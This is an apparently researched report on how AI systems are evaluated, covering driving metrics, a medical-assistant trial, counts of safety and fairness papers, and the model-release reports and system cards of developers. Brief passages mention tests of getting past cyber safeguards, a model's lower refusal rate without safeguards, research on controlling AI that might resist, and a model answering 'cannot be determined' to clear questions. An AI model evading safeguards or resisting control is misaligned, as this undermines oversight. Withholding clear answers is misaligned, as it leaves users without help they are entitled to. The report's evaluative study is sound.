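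*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM is an open-loop test that checks a planned four-second path for problems such as collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA.

The table shows how strongly each offline score correlated with driving performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The studies used different models and measures of driving, so only large differences between their correlations mean much.

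| Study | Offline score | Correlation with driving |
|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, front camera | 0.39 |
| | Squared steering error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues | Codevilla's error metric with a fixed threshold | 0.22 |
| | Codevilla's error metric with a relative threshold | 0.56 |
| | Error weighted by uncertainty | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM total | 0.90 |
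| | NAVSIM collision score | 0.45 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in driving performance. Codevilla's two threshold metrics had correlations of about 0.65 in the original, easier tests, so a metric that predicts driving performance in a simple town may not predict it in a busy one.

The NAVSIM total predicts the closed-loop driving score much better than an older metric, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, though eight systems are a small sample. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between the older metric and the driving score across seven systems. The scores they list give about −0.14, and with so few systems neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The system with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score.

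All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM's collision score, a range too narrow to predict much, so the low figure for that score is not evidence that careful systems crash more. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came third on NAVSIM overall and only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its Bench2Drive ranking to that benchmark's penalties for driving too slowly. A closed-loop score can therefore also be a poor measure of safety if it combines collisions with delays.

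*iPad* (2025), which introduces a driving system of that name, reports results for 20 versions of the system saved at different stages of training. Versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. This may be because the other cars in the open-loop test followed their recorded paths and did not react to the system's driving.

Scores for separate components can also mislead. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) pairs models that predict other road users' movements with planners that use those predictions. More accurate predictions did not always produce better driving, and some models with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well as the originals or better. Driving also depended on whether the predictions suited the planner and stayed consistent from one moment to the next, much as in the example of the pedestrian whom the detector kept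 losing.

In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches a junction and its detector misses the one vehicle that is about to hit the car. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of objects it finds with the share of its reports that are correct, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector handles everything else well. The example doesn't show how often such cases occur, and *EPSM* notes that detection performance and safety agree in most scenarios.

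The best counterevidence comes from the self-driving company Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that when researchers trained a family of models with increasing computing power, closed-loop failures fell steadily along with open-loop error. It concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

This result is compatible with most of the others, because the Waymo researchers compared larger and smaller versions of one design, whereas Wang and colleagues compared different designs. More computing power may improve most of a model's abilities together, while two designs can have the same average error but quite different weaknesses. A developer can therefore rely on an offline score more when scaling up its own model than when choosing between different designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a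 survey of the field, recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

Most of this closed-loop evidence comes from simulators. Aich and colleagues also tested models on small remote-controlled vehicles, where their new metric usually predicted performance well. But on longer outdoor routes, a simpler error metric predicted the overall driving score better than the new one did. None of these experiments measured how often a full-sized car would injure someone.

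### The medical assistant trial

The way doctors work can make a medical model's score misleading. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. It could score well on those X-rays and still miss patients who had not yet been treated.

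The safety of a model that gives advice also depends on the person who asks for it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant.

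Each participant had up to two scenarios, and for each one had to choose a response and name the conditions behind it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

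| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People given a model were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. Someone who had seen only the models' own results would have expected the people with a model to do better.

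The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, down from about 95% when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant left important details out of the first message. Many participants then failed to use a correct suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

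The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with the models' help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

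Replacing the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, did not solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Across scenarios, their results had no relationship to real people's for naming conditions and only a weak one for choosing a response. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either always right or always wrong about what to do. These results are a reason for caution about any benchmark with simulated users, including ImpactBench.

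The trial has limits. Its participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or less. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Today's models are much stronger and may be better at asking for details that users leave out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but do not know whether people using them will do better, and exam questions cannot measure that.

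Testing with people need not cost much. Paying 1,298 participants £2.25 each came to about £3,000, although the doctors' time and running the trial would have added to that.

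## How often research papers report fairness and safety

Few researchers do what the medical trial did and follow the people a model affects. Several groups have tried to estimate how few by reading conference papers or having a language model sort them. Conferences are a sensible place to look because machine learning researchers publish much of their most influential work there.

The answer depends on whether one counts papers that mention fairness, measure it on a model or measure it in a system in use. Suppose there is one paper of each kind on how to train a résumé screener:

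- **Paper A** announces in its abstract that it aims to make hiring fairer, but reports only accuracy.
- **Paper B** has an abstract about accuracy, but a table near the end compares error rates for men and women.
- **Paper C** follows 2,000 applicants through an employer's hiring process and reports who got interviews.

Somebody who reads only abstracts will count Paper A and miss Paper B. Somebody who looks only for fairness results will do the opposite.

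### What influential papers valued

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) counted how often papers presented various qualities as desirable. They checked every sentence in the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

Of the 100 papers, 96 mentioned performance, 89 mentioned generalization (how well a method works on new data), and 77 mentioned novelty. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers named no societal need that their research might serve, and only four argued rigorously for one. Ninety-eight did not mention possible negative effects, one mentioned them briefly, and one discussed them.

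To check consistency, the team had two people read 40% of the papers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was moderate on which values a paper contained (0.45, where 1 is perfect) and higher on the ratings for societal need (0.60) and negative effects (0.79). A few misjudged papers would make little difference to a result of 98 out of 100.

The choice of papers matters more. Birhane and colleagues picked influential papers because these shape what other researchers try to do, so the percentages describe influential papers rather than typical ones. They also skipped the results sections, so they could have missed a table like the one in Paper B. The newest papers in the sample are from 2019, before NeurIPS first asked authors for impact statements.

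### How many papers measured fairness

Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, examined what researchers did rather than what they said they cared about. They classified by hand the 461 papers presented as talks at the 2021 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference on language processing. They recorded each paper's metrics and whether it contributed to fairness, efficiency, coverage of several languages, or interpretability (making it possible to understand how a model reaches its answers).

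The study found that 38.8% of the papers used only accuracy or the F1 score, and 56.6% contributed to none of the four subjects. About 29 papers (6.3%) evaluated the bias or fairness of a method. Six of those came from the conference's ethics track, which leaves about 23 among the other 455 papers.

Only 6.1% of the papers contributed to more than one of the four subjects, and most of those were about efficiency. Ruder and colleagues attribute this to habit. Researchers learn what a normal experiment looks like, and when they depart from it, they change one thing at a time. They therefore usually study fairness only in English and usually measure only accuracy when they study other languages.

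Hutchinson and colleagues based their critique of how machine learning models are evaluated on a survey of 200 papers. They took 100 from ACL (natural language processing, 2017 to 2021), 75 from CVPR (computer vision, 2019 to 2021) and 25 from MICCAI (medical imaging, 2021). None of the 195 papers that evaluated a model included a fairness analysis.

Other safeguards were also rare. Only 31 papers tested whether a difference between models was statistically significant, and only 26 gave error bars or another measure of uncertainty. None of the CVPR papers reported significance. In 175 papers, the test data came from the same source as the training data, while 53 papers used data from elsewhere, some of them in addition to same-source data. Researchers who neglected fairness therefore often also failed to show whether their improvements in accuracy could be due to luck. This is at least as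 consistent with a general habit of thin evaluation as with a particular indifference to fairness.

The authors divided the papers among themselves by field, so most of the labels probably depend on a single reader. Can a rate of zero be right if Ruder and colleagues found 6.3% at ACL in 2021? Hutchinson and colleagues read only 20 papers from that year's conference. If 6.3% of papers evaluate fairness, the chance that a random 20 include none is

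$$(1 - 0.063)^{20} \approx 0.27$$

so the two results for 2021 are compatible. But if the rate had been 6.3% in all five years, the chance of finding none in the 97 ACL papers that evaluated a model would be only about 0.2%. Either fairness work was rarer before 2021, or the two teams had different ideas of what counts as a fairness evaluation.

Researchers who specialise in testing did somewhat better. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers on testing machine learning, published up to June 2019. Of these, 38.7% were about testing correctness, 26.8% robustness and security, and 12.0% fairness. The papers concentrated on offline testing, which is done before release, and Zhang and colleagues called for more research on testing after release.

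All of these counts are now history. They end in or before 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Sixty-nine thousand abstracts

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the newest count, and it covers far more papers than earlier counts but less of each paper's text. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences are about machine learning, three about language processing, and three about ethics and society.

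The models classified papers using only their titles and abstracts. A first pass put each paper into one of four classes (safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning) and kept the 8,374 assigned to safety or ethics. A more detailed second pass dropped papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor concern. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, together 9.2% of all the papers classified.

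Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total, but their number rose from 318 to 1,213 as the conferences grew. Together, the two classes went from about 5% of accepted papers to about 12%.

But "ethics" covers much more than fairness. Only 1,778 of the papers, or 2.6% of everything the conferences accepted, were mainly about fairness and discrimination. Another 976 were about privacy and surveillance, and nearly half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML were about privacy.

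### Two definitions of safety

Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly. They counted a paper as safety research only if it was about aligning highly capable AI systems (making them pursue the goals people intend), interpreting them or securing them, with dangers such as misuse, catastrophic accidents or loss of human control in mind. They chose this definition because it matches the policies in which leading AI developers state which risks would make them act.

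Under this definition, a paper about a pedestrian detector that fails in the rain counts as reliability research. Most driving research that compares offline scores with closed-loop driving would therefore not count as safety research, even though it is about whether cars crash.

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, defined safety more widely, to include whether advanced systems are robust and reliable. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for more than 200 keywords, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, split almost equally between safety and ethics.

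Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of those papers in their own data and compared the labels. The table leaves out 344 papers about explaining models' answers, which they treated separately.

| Silva and Oduro's class | Papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics (2,091) | Papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety (1,882) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 81.1% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 4.7% | 27.3% |
| Reliability | 4.5% | 31.0% |
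| General machine learning | 9.6% | 32.1% |

The two teams mostly agreed about which papers concern ethics, but they agreed on only about a quarter of the safety papers. Both teams' definitions of safety are valid. The wider one suits readers who think of safety as engineers do, as the absence of accidents, while the narrower one suits readers interested in the dangers of very capable AI.

The wider definition produced a smaller share of papers than the narrower one, 6.3% against 9.2%, probably largely because of the search method. Only papers containing at least one of the keywords could be counted, and when Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on papers they had already labelled, the search missed about 9% of the safety papers and 20% of the ethics papers. Their data also lack NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, for 2025, the year with the most safety research.

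They also found that 83.1% of collaborations in their network of researchers were between people in the same category, and that only 9.5% of the papers matched keywords for both safety and ethics. Few papers therefore seem to study both fairness and safety, just as few papers in Ruder and colleagues' count covered two subjects.

### How far to trust the labels

A language model that sorts 69,290 abstracts will make mistakes. To estimate how many, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family label samples of the same abstracts. They report how often the two models agreed, and also Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

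$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the models agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect.

On whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics at all, the models agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. On whether the concern was central enough to confirm the paper, they agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. The reason is that most papers pass this step, so two models that say yes to nearly everything will usually agree. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

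$$p_e = \frac{0.85 - 0.46}{1 - 0.46} \approx 0.72$$

which means that chance alone would produce 72% agreement. Silva and Oduro also report a different statistic that copes better with lopsided labels, and it gives a more reassuring 0.79.

One author then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original label in 96 of them. At the confirmation step, the original label was upheld in 29 of 34 cases. This procedure cannot catch errors that both models made. But the share of safety papers rose thirteenfold, and the papers that passed only the first step show the same growth, so mislabelling is very unlikely to explain the increase. The exact figure for any one year is less certain.

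Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of their model's decisions by hand, and their two annotators agreed on 111. They report a kappa of 0.925, but 111 out of 120 is 92.5%, so the figure appears to be raw agreement without correction for chance.

Silva and Oduro publish agreement figures, but not for the labels that record what kind of evidence each paper used. Those labels are the most useful for judging whether researchers evaluate systems or only models.

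### Evidence from models and evidence from use

A paper could have more than one label for its methods and evidence, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
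| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers rely almost entirely on evidence about models, partly because of what they study. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it can misbehave) and training models to be aligned make up 72% of the safety papers, and researchers usually do this work without a particular use in mind. Few papers directly address the dangers that define the field. Only 28, or 1.3%, were about controlling AI systems that might resist, detecting deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

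Silva and Oduro do not calculate what share of all papers draw on deployed systems, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Taking 0.8% of the safety papers and 4.8% of the ethics papers gives

$$0.008 \times 2{,}182 + 0.048 \times 4{,}226 \approx 17 + 203 = 220$$

and 220 out of 69,290 is about 0.3%.

The true number is probably higher. The models processed only abstracts, so they would miss a deployed system described later in the paper. They also recorded evidence only for the 6,408 papers that focused on ethics or safety. A paper about a recommender system might include a trial with real users and compare the results by sex, but if its abstract was about accuracy, the first pass would have classified it as general machine learning and the models would not have recorded its evidence. The corpus also excludes journals and workshops, which presumably publish some studies of systems in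 use.

However, the 220 papers may include some model-level evaluations, because they only had to draw on a deployed system, not evaluate it by the outcomes it produces. Researchers could meet that condition by sending test questions to a commercial product without observing any users. The 0.3% figure is therefore a lower bound on the share of papers that use evidence from deployed systems, not on the share that evaluate systems by their outcomes.

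Also counting papers with audits or data from participants would bring the total to at most about 870, or 1.3% of the corpus. This upper limit assumes that no paper has more than one of these labels.

Many machine learning papers propose an algorithm or prove a theorem, and have no deployed system to study. Researchers who worry about future AI systems also cannot wait for someone to deploy one. The share of safety and ethics papers that study a deployed system is therefore more informative than the share of all papers, but it is also low, at about 3.4%. Among safety papers alone it is 0.8%, or roughly 17 papers in six years.

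### The counts and the argument built on them

Silva and Oduro use their counts in a political argument that AI safety, as leading developers define it, leaves out harm to Black people. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they trace this omission to a Western idea of humanity that took white, middle-class men as its model. Among the 2,182 safety papers, they found 8 whose abstracts mention race and none that name Black communities.

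Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions put most research on bias in language models in the ethics class, so race was bound to be rare in the safety class. They therefore also checked the words papers used to describe racial harm, regardless of class. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm as a safety problem. This is good evidence of how researchers divide up their subject, but it cannot show why. One simple explanation is that researchers who study discrimination already had their own conferences and vocabulary when the safety field began to grow.

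The figures for deployed systems and automated metrics do not depend on the paper's argument. A critic of the paper's politics could use the same labels and get the same 0.3%.

Silva and Oduro found that 77.8% of the ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with only 11.3% of the safety papers. They did not count general references to harmful content or catastrophic risk, so the other 88.7% of safety papers could include some whose abstracts warn of a catastrophe for everybody.

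### Medical imaging and driving

Researchers in applied fields have more reason to think about how a model will be used, because they know roughly who will use it and on whom. The 25 medical imaging papers that Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed were somewhat more careful than the rest of their sample. Ten had error bars, compared with 6 of the 73 papers from CVPR. But none analysed fairness, and only four used test data from a different source than the training data. Because the sample is small, the true rate of fairness analyses could still be as high as about 11%.

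*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger count, but of competitions rather than papers. It covers 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023, comprising 458 tasks such as outlining a tumour on a brain scan. These competitions matter because researchers keep using their data as benchmarks for years, and some lead to products. One on mammograms led to MammoScreen, which American regulators have cleared for clinical use.

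Reinke and colleagues examined whether the data represent the world's patients and whether other researchers can legally reuse them. Of the tasks, 70% used data from the United States and 1.0% used data from Africa. Only 26% reported the patients' ages. Despite its title, the paper did not test whether models worked equally well for different patients.

These gaps limit what anyone can measure later. If the organisers of a competition don't record patients' ages, nobody can use its data to find out whether a model misses more tumours in older patients. Even if they do record age, they could still rank the entries by average accuracy alone.

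An older survey of safety-critical systems shows how easily a search method can determine the result. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) suspected that engineers were putting machine learning into such systems faster than they were checking whether it was safe. They searched 16 journals and conferences from 2015 to 2020, mostly for titles that combined a word such as "safety" or "risk" with a machine learning term. The 140 papers they found did not support their suspicion, since 38 were about using machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems and 36 were about the safety of systems that contain it.

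An engineer who adds machine learning to a car may not put "safety" in the paper's title, so they then searched two transport conferences using only machine learning terms. They found no papers on the safety of systems with machine learning components in six years of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, and only a couple at the other conference, although papers that use machine learning in vehicles were common at both. The survey ended in 2020, when research on the safety of such systems was already increasing elsewhere, so it is a better guide to the method's pitfalls than to the current state of driving research.

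### Why the counts do not form a trend

It is tempting to arrange these percentages by date and read off the progress.

| Count | Papers | What a paper needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 highly cited, 2008–2019 | A reference to possible negative effects | 2% |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | 195 sampled, 2017–2021 | A fairness analysis | 0% |
| Ruder and colleagues | 461 talks, 2021 | An evaluation of bias or fairness | 6.3% |
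| Silva and Oduro | 20,160 accepted in 2025 | Safety or ethics as a main concern | 12.4% |

The last three figures rise steeply, but they do not all measure the same thing. Silva and Oduro could count Paper A, which promises fairer hiring and reports only accuracy, but would not count Paper B, which has a table of error rates. Hutchinson and colleagues would count only Paper B. If every researcher who now writes papers like B wrote papers like A instead, a line through the figures would go up while the number of fairness measurements went down.

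The samples also differ. Highly cited papers are not typical, and three of the ten conferences in the newest count focus on ethics and society. In 2025, those three published 2.3% of the papers but 31% of the ethics papers. Without them, that year's ethics share falls from 6.0% to 4.2%.

Comparisons over time are reliable only within a single count, where the definition and the conferences stay the same. Silva and Oduro's count therefore shows that safety research has grown. Roytburg and Miller's count also rose, from 510 safety and ethics papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, although part of that increase comes from the growth of the conferences.

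This growth makes one part of the original critique out of date. The leading machine learning conferences no longer treat safety as a marginal subject. In 2025, even under a narrow definition, safety was the main subject or an equal one in about one paper in sixteen. Safety work grew while the field was still competing on benchmarks, which is further evidence that such competition does not exclude it. Fairness work has not grown similarly.

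The criticism that researchers evaluate models instead of systems still holds. The growth of safety research has if anything strengthened it, because researchers have largely treated safety as another property to score. The ten conferences accepted more than a thousand safety papers in 2025 alone, and nearly all the safety papers from the six years rely on automated metrics.

The growth also doesn't show whether ordinary papers have changed. Hutchinson and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers who propose a new model routinely check it for fairness, as they do for accuracy, rather than how many papers are about fairness. Nearly 88% of the papers from 2025 are about neither safety nor ethics, and an abstract seldom reveals whether the full paper includes a table like Paper B's. Someone would have to read a sample of those papers in full to find out.

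## What AI developers report when they release models

Companies that build widely used AI models describe many of their tests outside conference papers, in documents they publish when they release a model, such as model cards and system cards. Buyers and regulators often rely on these reports instead of running their own tests.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined the reports that developers published with 186 model releases from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. They also examined 248 sources published after a release. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer tested both its own models and other companies' models.

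Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, according to how much detail it contained. For example, a developer that publishes nothing about gender bias scores 0, and one that writes only "we check for gender bias" scores 1. A developer scores 2 if it gives a result on a named benchmark with little explanation, and 3 if it describes the test well enough for readers to understand or repeat it. A developer can score 3 even if its model does badly on the test or the test itself is poor, as long as the description is thorough.

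Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them scored the same item independently, they agreed exactly 85% of the time.

### Silence and thin reporting

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, but the two averages count missing tests differently. A developer got a zero for every subject its release report left out. Reuel and colleagues found third-party evaluations by searching for tests on these subjects, so an outsider who never tested a model for bias did not lower the average. The 2.64 therefore means that outsiders who run a test usually describe it well, not that they test most models on most of these subjects.

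The release reports were silent on two thirds of the possible entries:

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |
| Financial cost | 54% |
| Environmental cost | 59% |
| Disparate performance (working better for some groups than others) | 65% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Privacy | 83% |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 92% |

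Reuel and colleagues' quarterly figures give an average of about 0.56 for the release reports alone. The 0.77 is higher apparently because it includes fuller reports that developers published later. Since only about 33% of the entries contain anything, the average for those entries is

$$\frac{0.56}{0.33} \approx 1.7$$

When developers report on a subject, they typically give something between a vague mention and a bare benchmark result. Slightly more than half of the gap between 0.56 and 2.64 comes from developers not reporting on a subject at all, and the rest comes from reports that give little detail.

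Fairness in hiring would fall mainly under bias and disparate performance, and each was missing from about two thirds of the release reports. Outsiders can fill some of that gap by prompting a model themselves. They cannot examine working conditions this way, and the study found no third-party evaluations of them. Outsiders also concentrate on popular models, and their results may come too late. Even OpenAI's own fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did, when many people had already chosen it.

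### Differences among developers

| Developer | Releases | Bias | Disparate performance | Environmental cost | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| Cohere | 6 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
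| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Like any leaderboard score that combines several properties, the overall average can hide large differences between them. Meta comes second largely because it reported its environmental impact in detail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scores low overall partly because it reported nothing on environmental impact or working conditions, although it reported much more on bias than Mistral did. The columns on bias and disparate performance would be more useful than the average to an employer choosing a model for a hiring tool.

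Commercial pressure does not fully explain the low scores, because non-profits averaged 0.56 on their release reports, the same as industry, and government developers averaged 0.36. Academic developers averaged 0.77.

### A fall and a partial recovery

Combining the quarterly averages into years gives the following picture.

| Year | Releases | Bias | Disparate performance | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
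|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Reporting on environmental impact fell steeply, and reporting on bias fell by more than a third. Reuel and colleagues also found declines across successive releases by the same developer, so new developers who never reported much could explain only part of the drop. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

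In the third quarter of 2025, the last in the study, the average over all seven subjects was 0.66, up from 0.28 in the second. The average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, its highest since early 2023, while the average for environmental cost fell slightly further. There were only 11 releases in the third quarter and 22 in the second, so the rise may mostly reflect which developers happened to release models. It is still a reason to be less confident about the decline in bias reporting than about the decline in environmental reporting.

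To find out why developers report so little, the researchers interviewed ten people, five at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. One company employee said that bias was not a priority at the moment because of the political climate, and that "it's something we downplay". The same employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad.

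Some reasons were technical. Bias depends heavily on context, and one interviewee complained of having no tests for bias. A developer may need to know where its computers are to work out a model's environmental impact, and some providers of computing power refuse to reveal this. But developers reported far more about environmental impact in 2022, so difficulty cannot be the main reason that this reporting fell.

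The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking for explanations. The answers are therefore informed guesses made in hindsight, and ten people are too few to establish which reason mattered most. Still, the answers fit the scores. Interviewees said companies worry that toxic output can damage their reputation, and developers reported more on sensitive content than on any other subject.

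### Two things the scores leave out

The study excluded tests for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. It therefore left out evaluations that developers had run with outside groups such as METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models. A developer could publish far more of such testing than before without raising its scores in the study.

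The study also covered only properties of models, not their effects in use. Reuel and colleagues limited it this way because a developer of general-purpose models often lacks the knowledge to test each application. A developer could therefore score a 3 on every subject without ever having done a system-level evaluation.

### What a long system card tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, has 232 pages, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Other companies publish less. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's card for that model stingy by comparison. In an earlier post, *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google's brief report on Gemini 3 Pro often named a test without giving its results, and that Anthropic's 150-page card also did this in several places.

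A longer card does not necessarily cover more of the system. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September, describes tests at several levels:

| Test | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Questions about bias, elections and users' wellbeing | The model's answers |
| Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons | The model's abilities |
| Tasks in Claude Code, a programming tool, and in operating a computer | The model inside a product's software, without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have |
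| Attempts to get past the safeguards against cyberattacks | The product's safeguards |
| Speed of Anthropic's own research | Real use, by one company's staff |

In the third row, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The test was run without safeguards, which is sensible if the aim is to learn what happens when they fail. But customers use the product with safeguards on, so this refusal rate does not show how often a malicious customer would succeed.

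Safeguards can also cause harm. Those against cyberattacks, for example, can delay legitimate security engineers by raising false alarms. Anthropic set these safeguards more cautiously than usual for Opus 5.5 while it worked on reducing false alarms.

Earlier the same month, Anthropic had released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A test of the shared model alone could not distinguish a product that blocks a dangerous request from one that answers it.

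*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review, questions how the card treats a weakness in the May 2026 model. Opus 4.8 was less robust than its predecessor when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. According to the card, safeguards close this gap. The reviewer doubted this because the safeguards are added at deployment and the model itself remains weaker.

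The same review shows how a fairness result can look better than it is. On a standard bias test, Claude models' accuracy on questions with clear answers fell from 88% to 81% to 72% over recent versions, while Opus 4.8's bias score stayed close to zero. When Opus 4.8 got such a question wrong, it nearly always answered that the answer could not be determined. The reviewer accepted Anthropic's view that this was harmless caution. It might do more harm in a hiring tool, because a model that will not draw a conclusion from a clear résumé is of little use to the applicant.

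### Simulated use and real use

Developers increasingly test how a model behaves over a whole task, which is closer to real use than a list of questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives the number as roughly 2,000. Anthropic based some of its newer tests on real incidents, which probably makes them more realistic, but the model's actions in them still don't affect real people. Simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the British trial of medical assistants, so developers need to check how realistic their simulations are.

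OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) states that its results come from an "offline setting" unless otherwise noted. Before the release, OpenAI also collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners. This feedback may well reveal problems that no benchmark contains. But early customers are not a random sample, and a company that tries out a tool for screening job applicants can report that it saves time without learning which qualified applicants the tool rejected.

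The real-use measurement in the Opus 5.5 card covers Anthropic itself. The company examined the system-level question of whether AI had doubled the pace of its development work and found no sustained speedup of that size.

METR (2026), an outside group, assessed whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, or would do so once staff used Opus 5.5. It did not assess the model's alignment. METR relied mainly on the model's performance on difficult tasks. It had ten business days of access for testing and used five tasks. It was unpaid and wrote the first draft of the text, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. A developer's own report can therefore include a third-party evaluation, but how independent that evaluation is depends on the terms of access.

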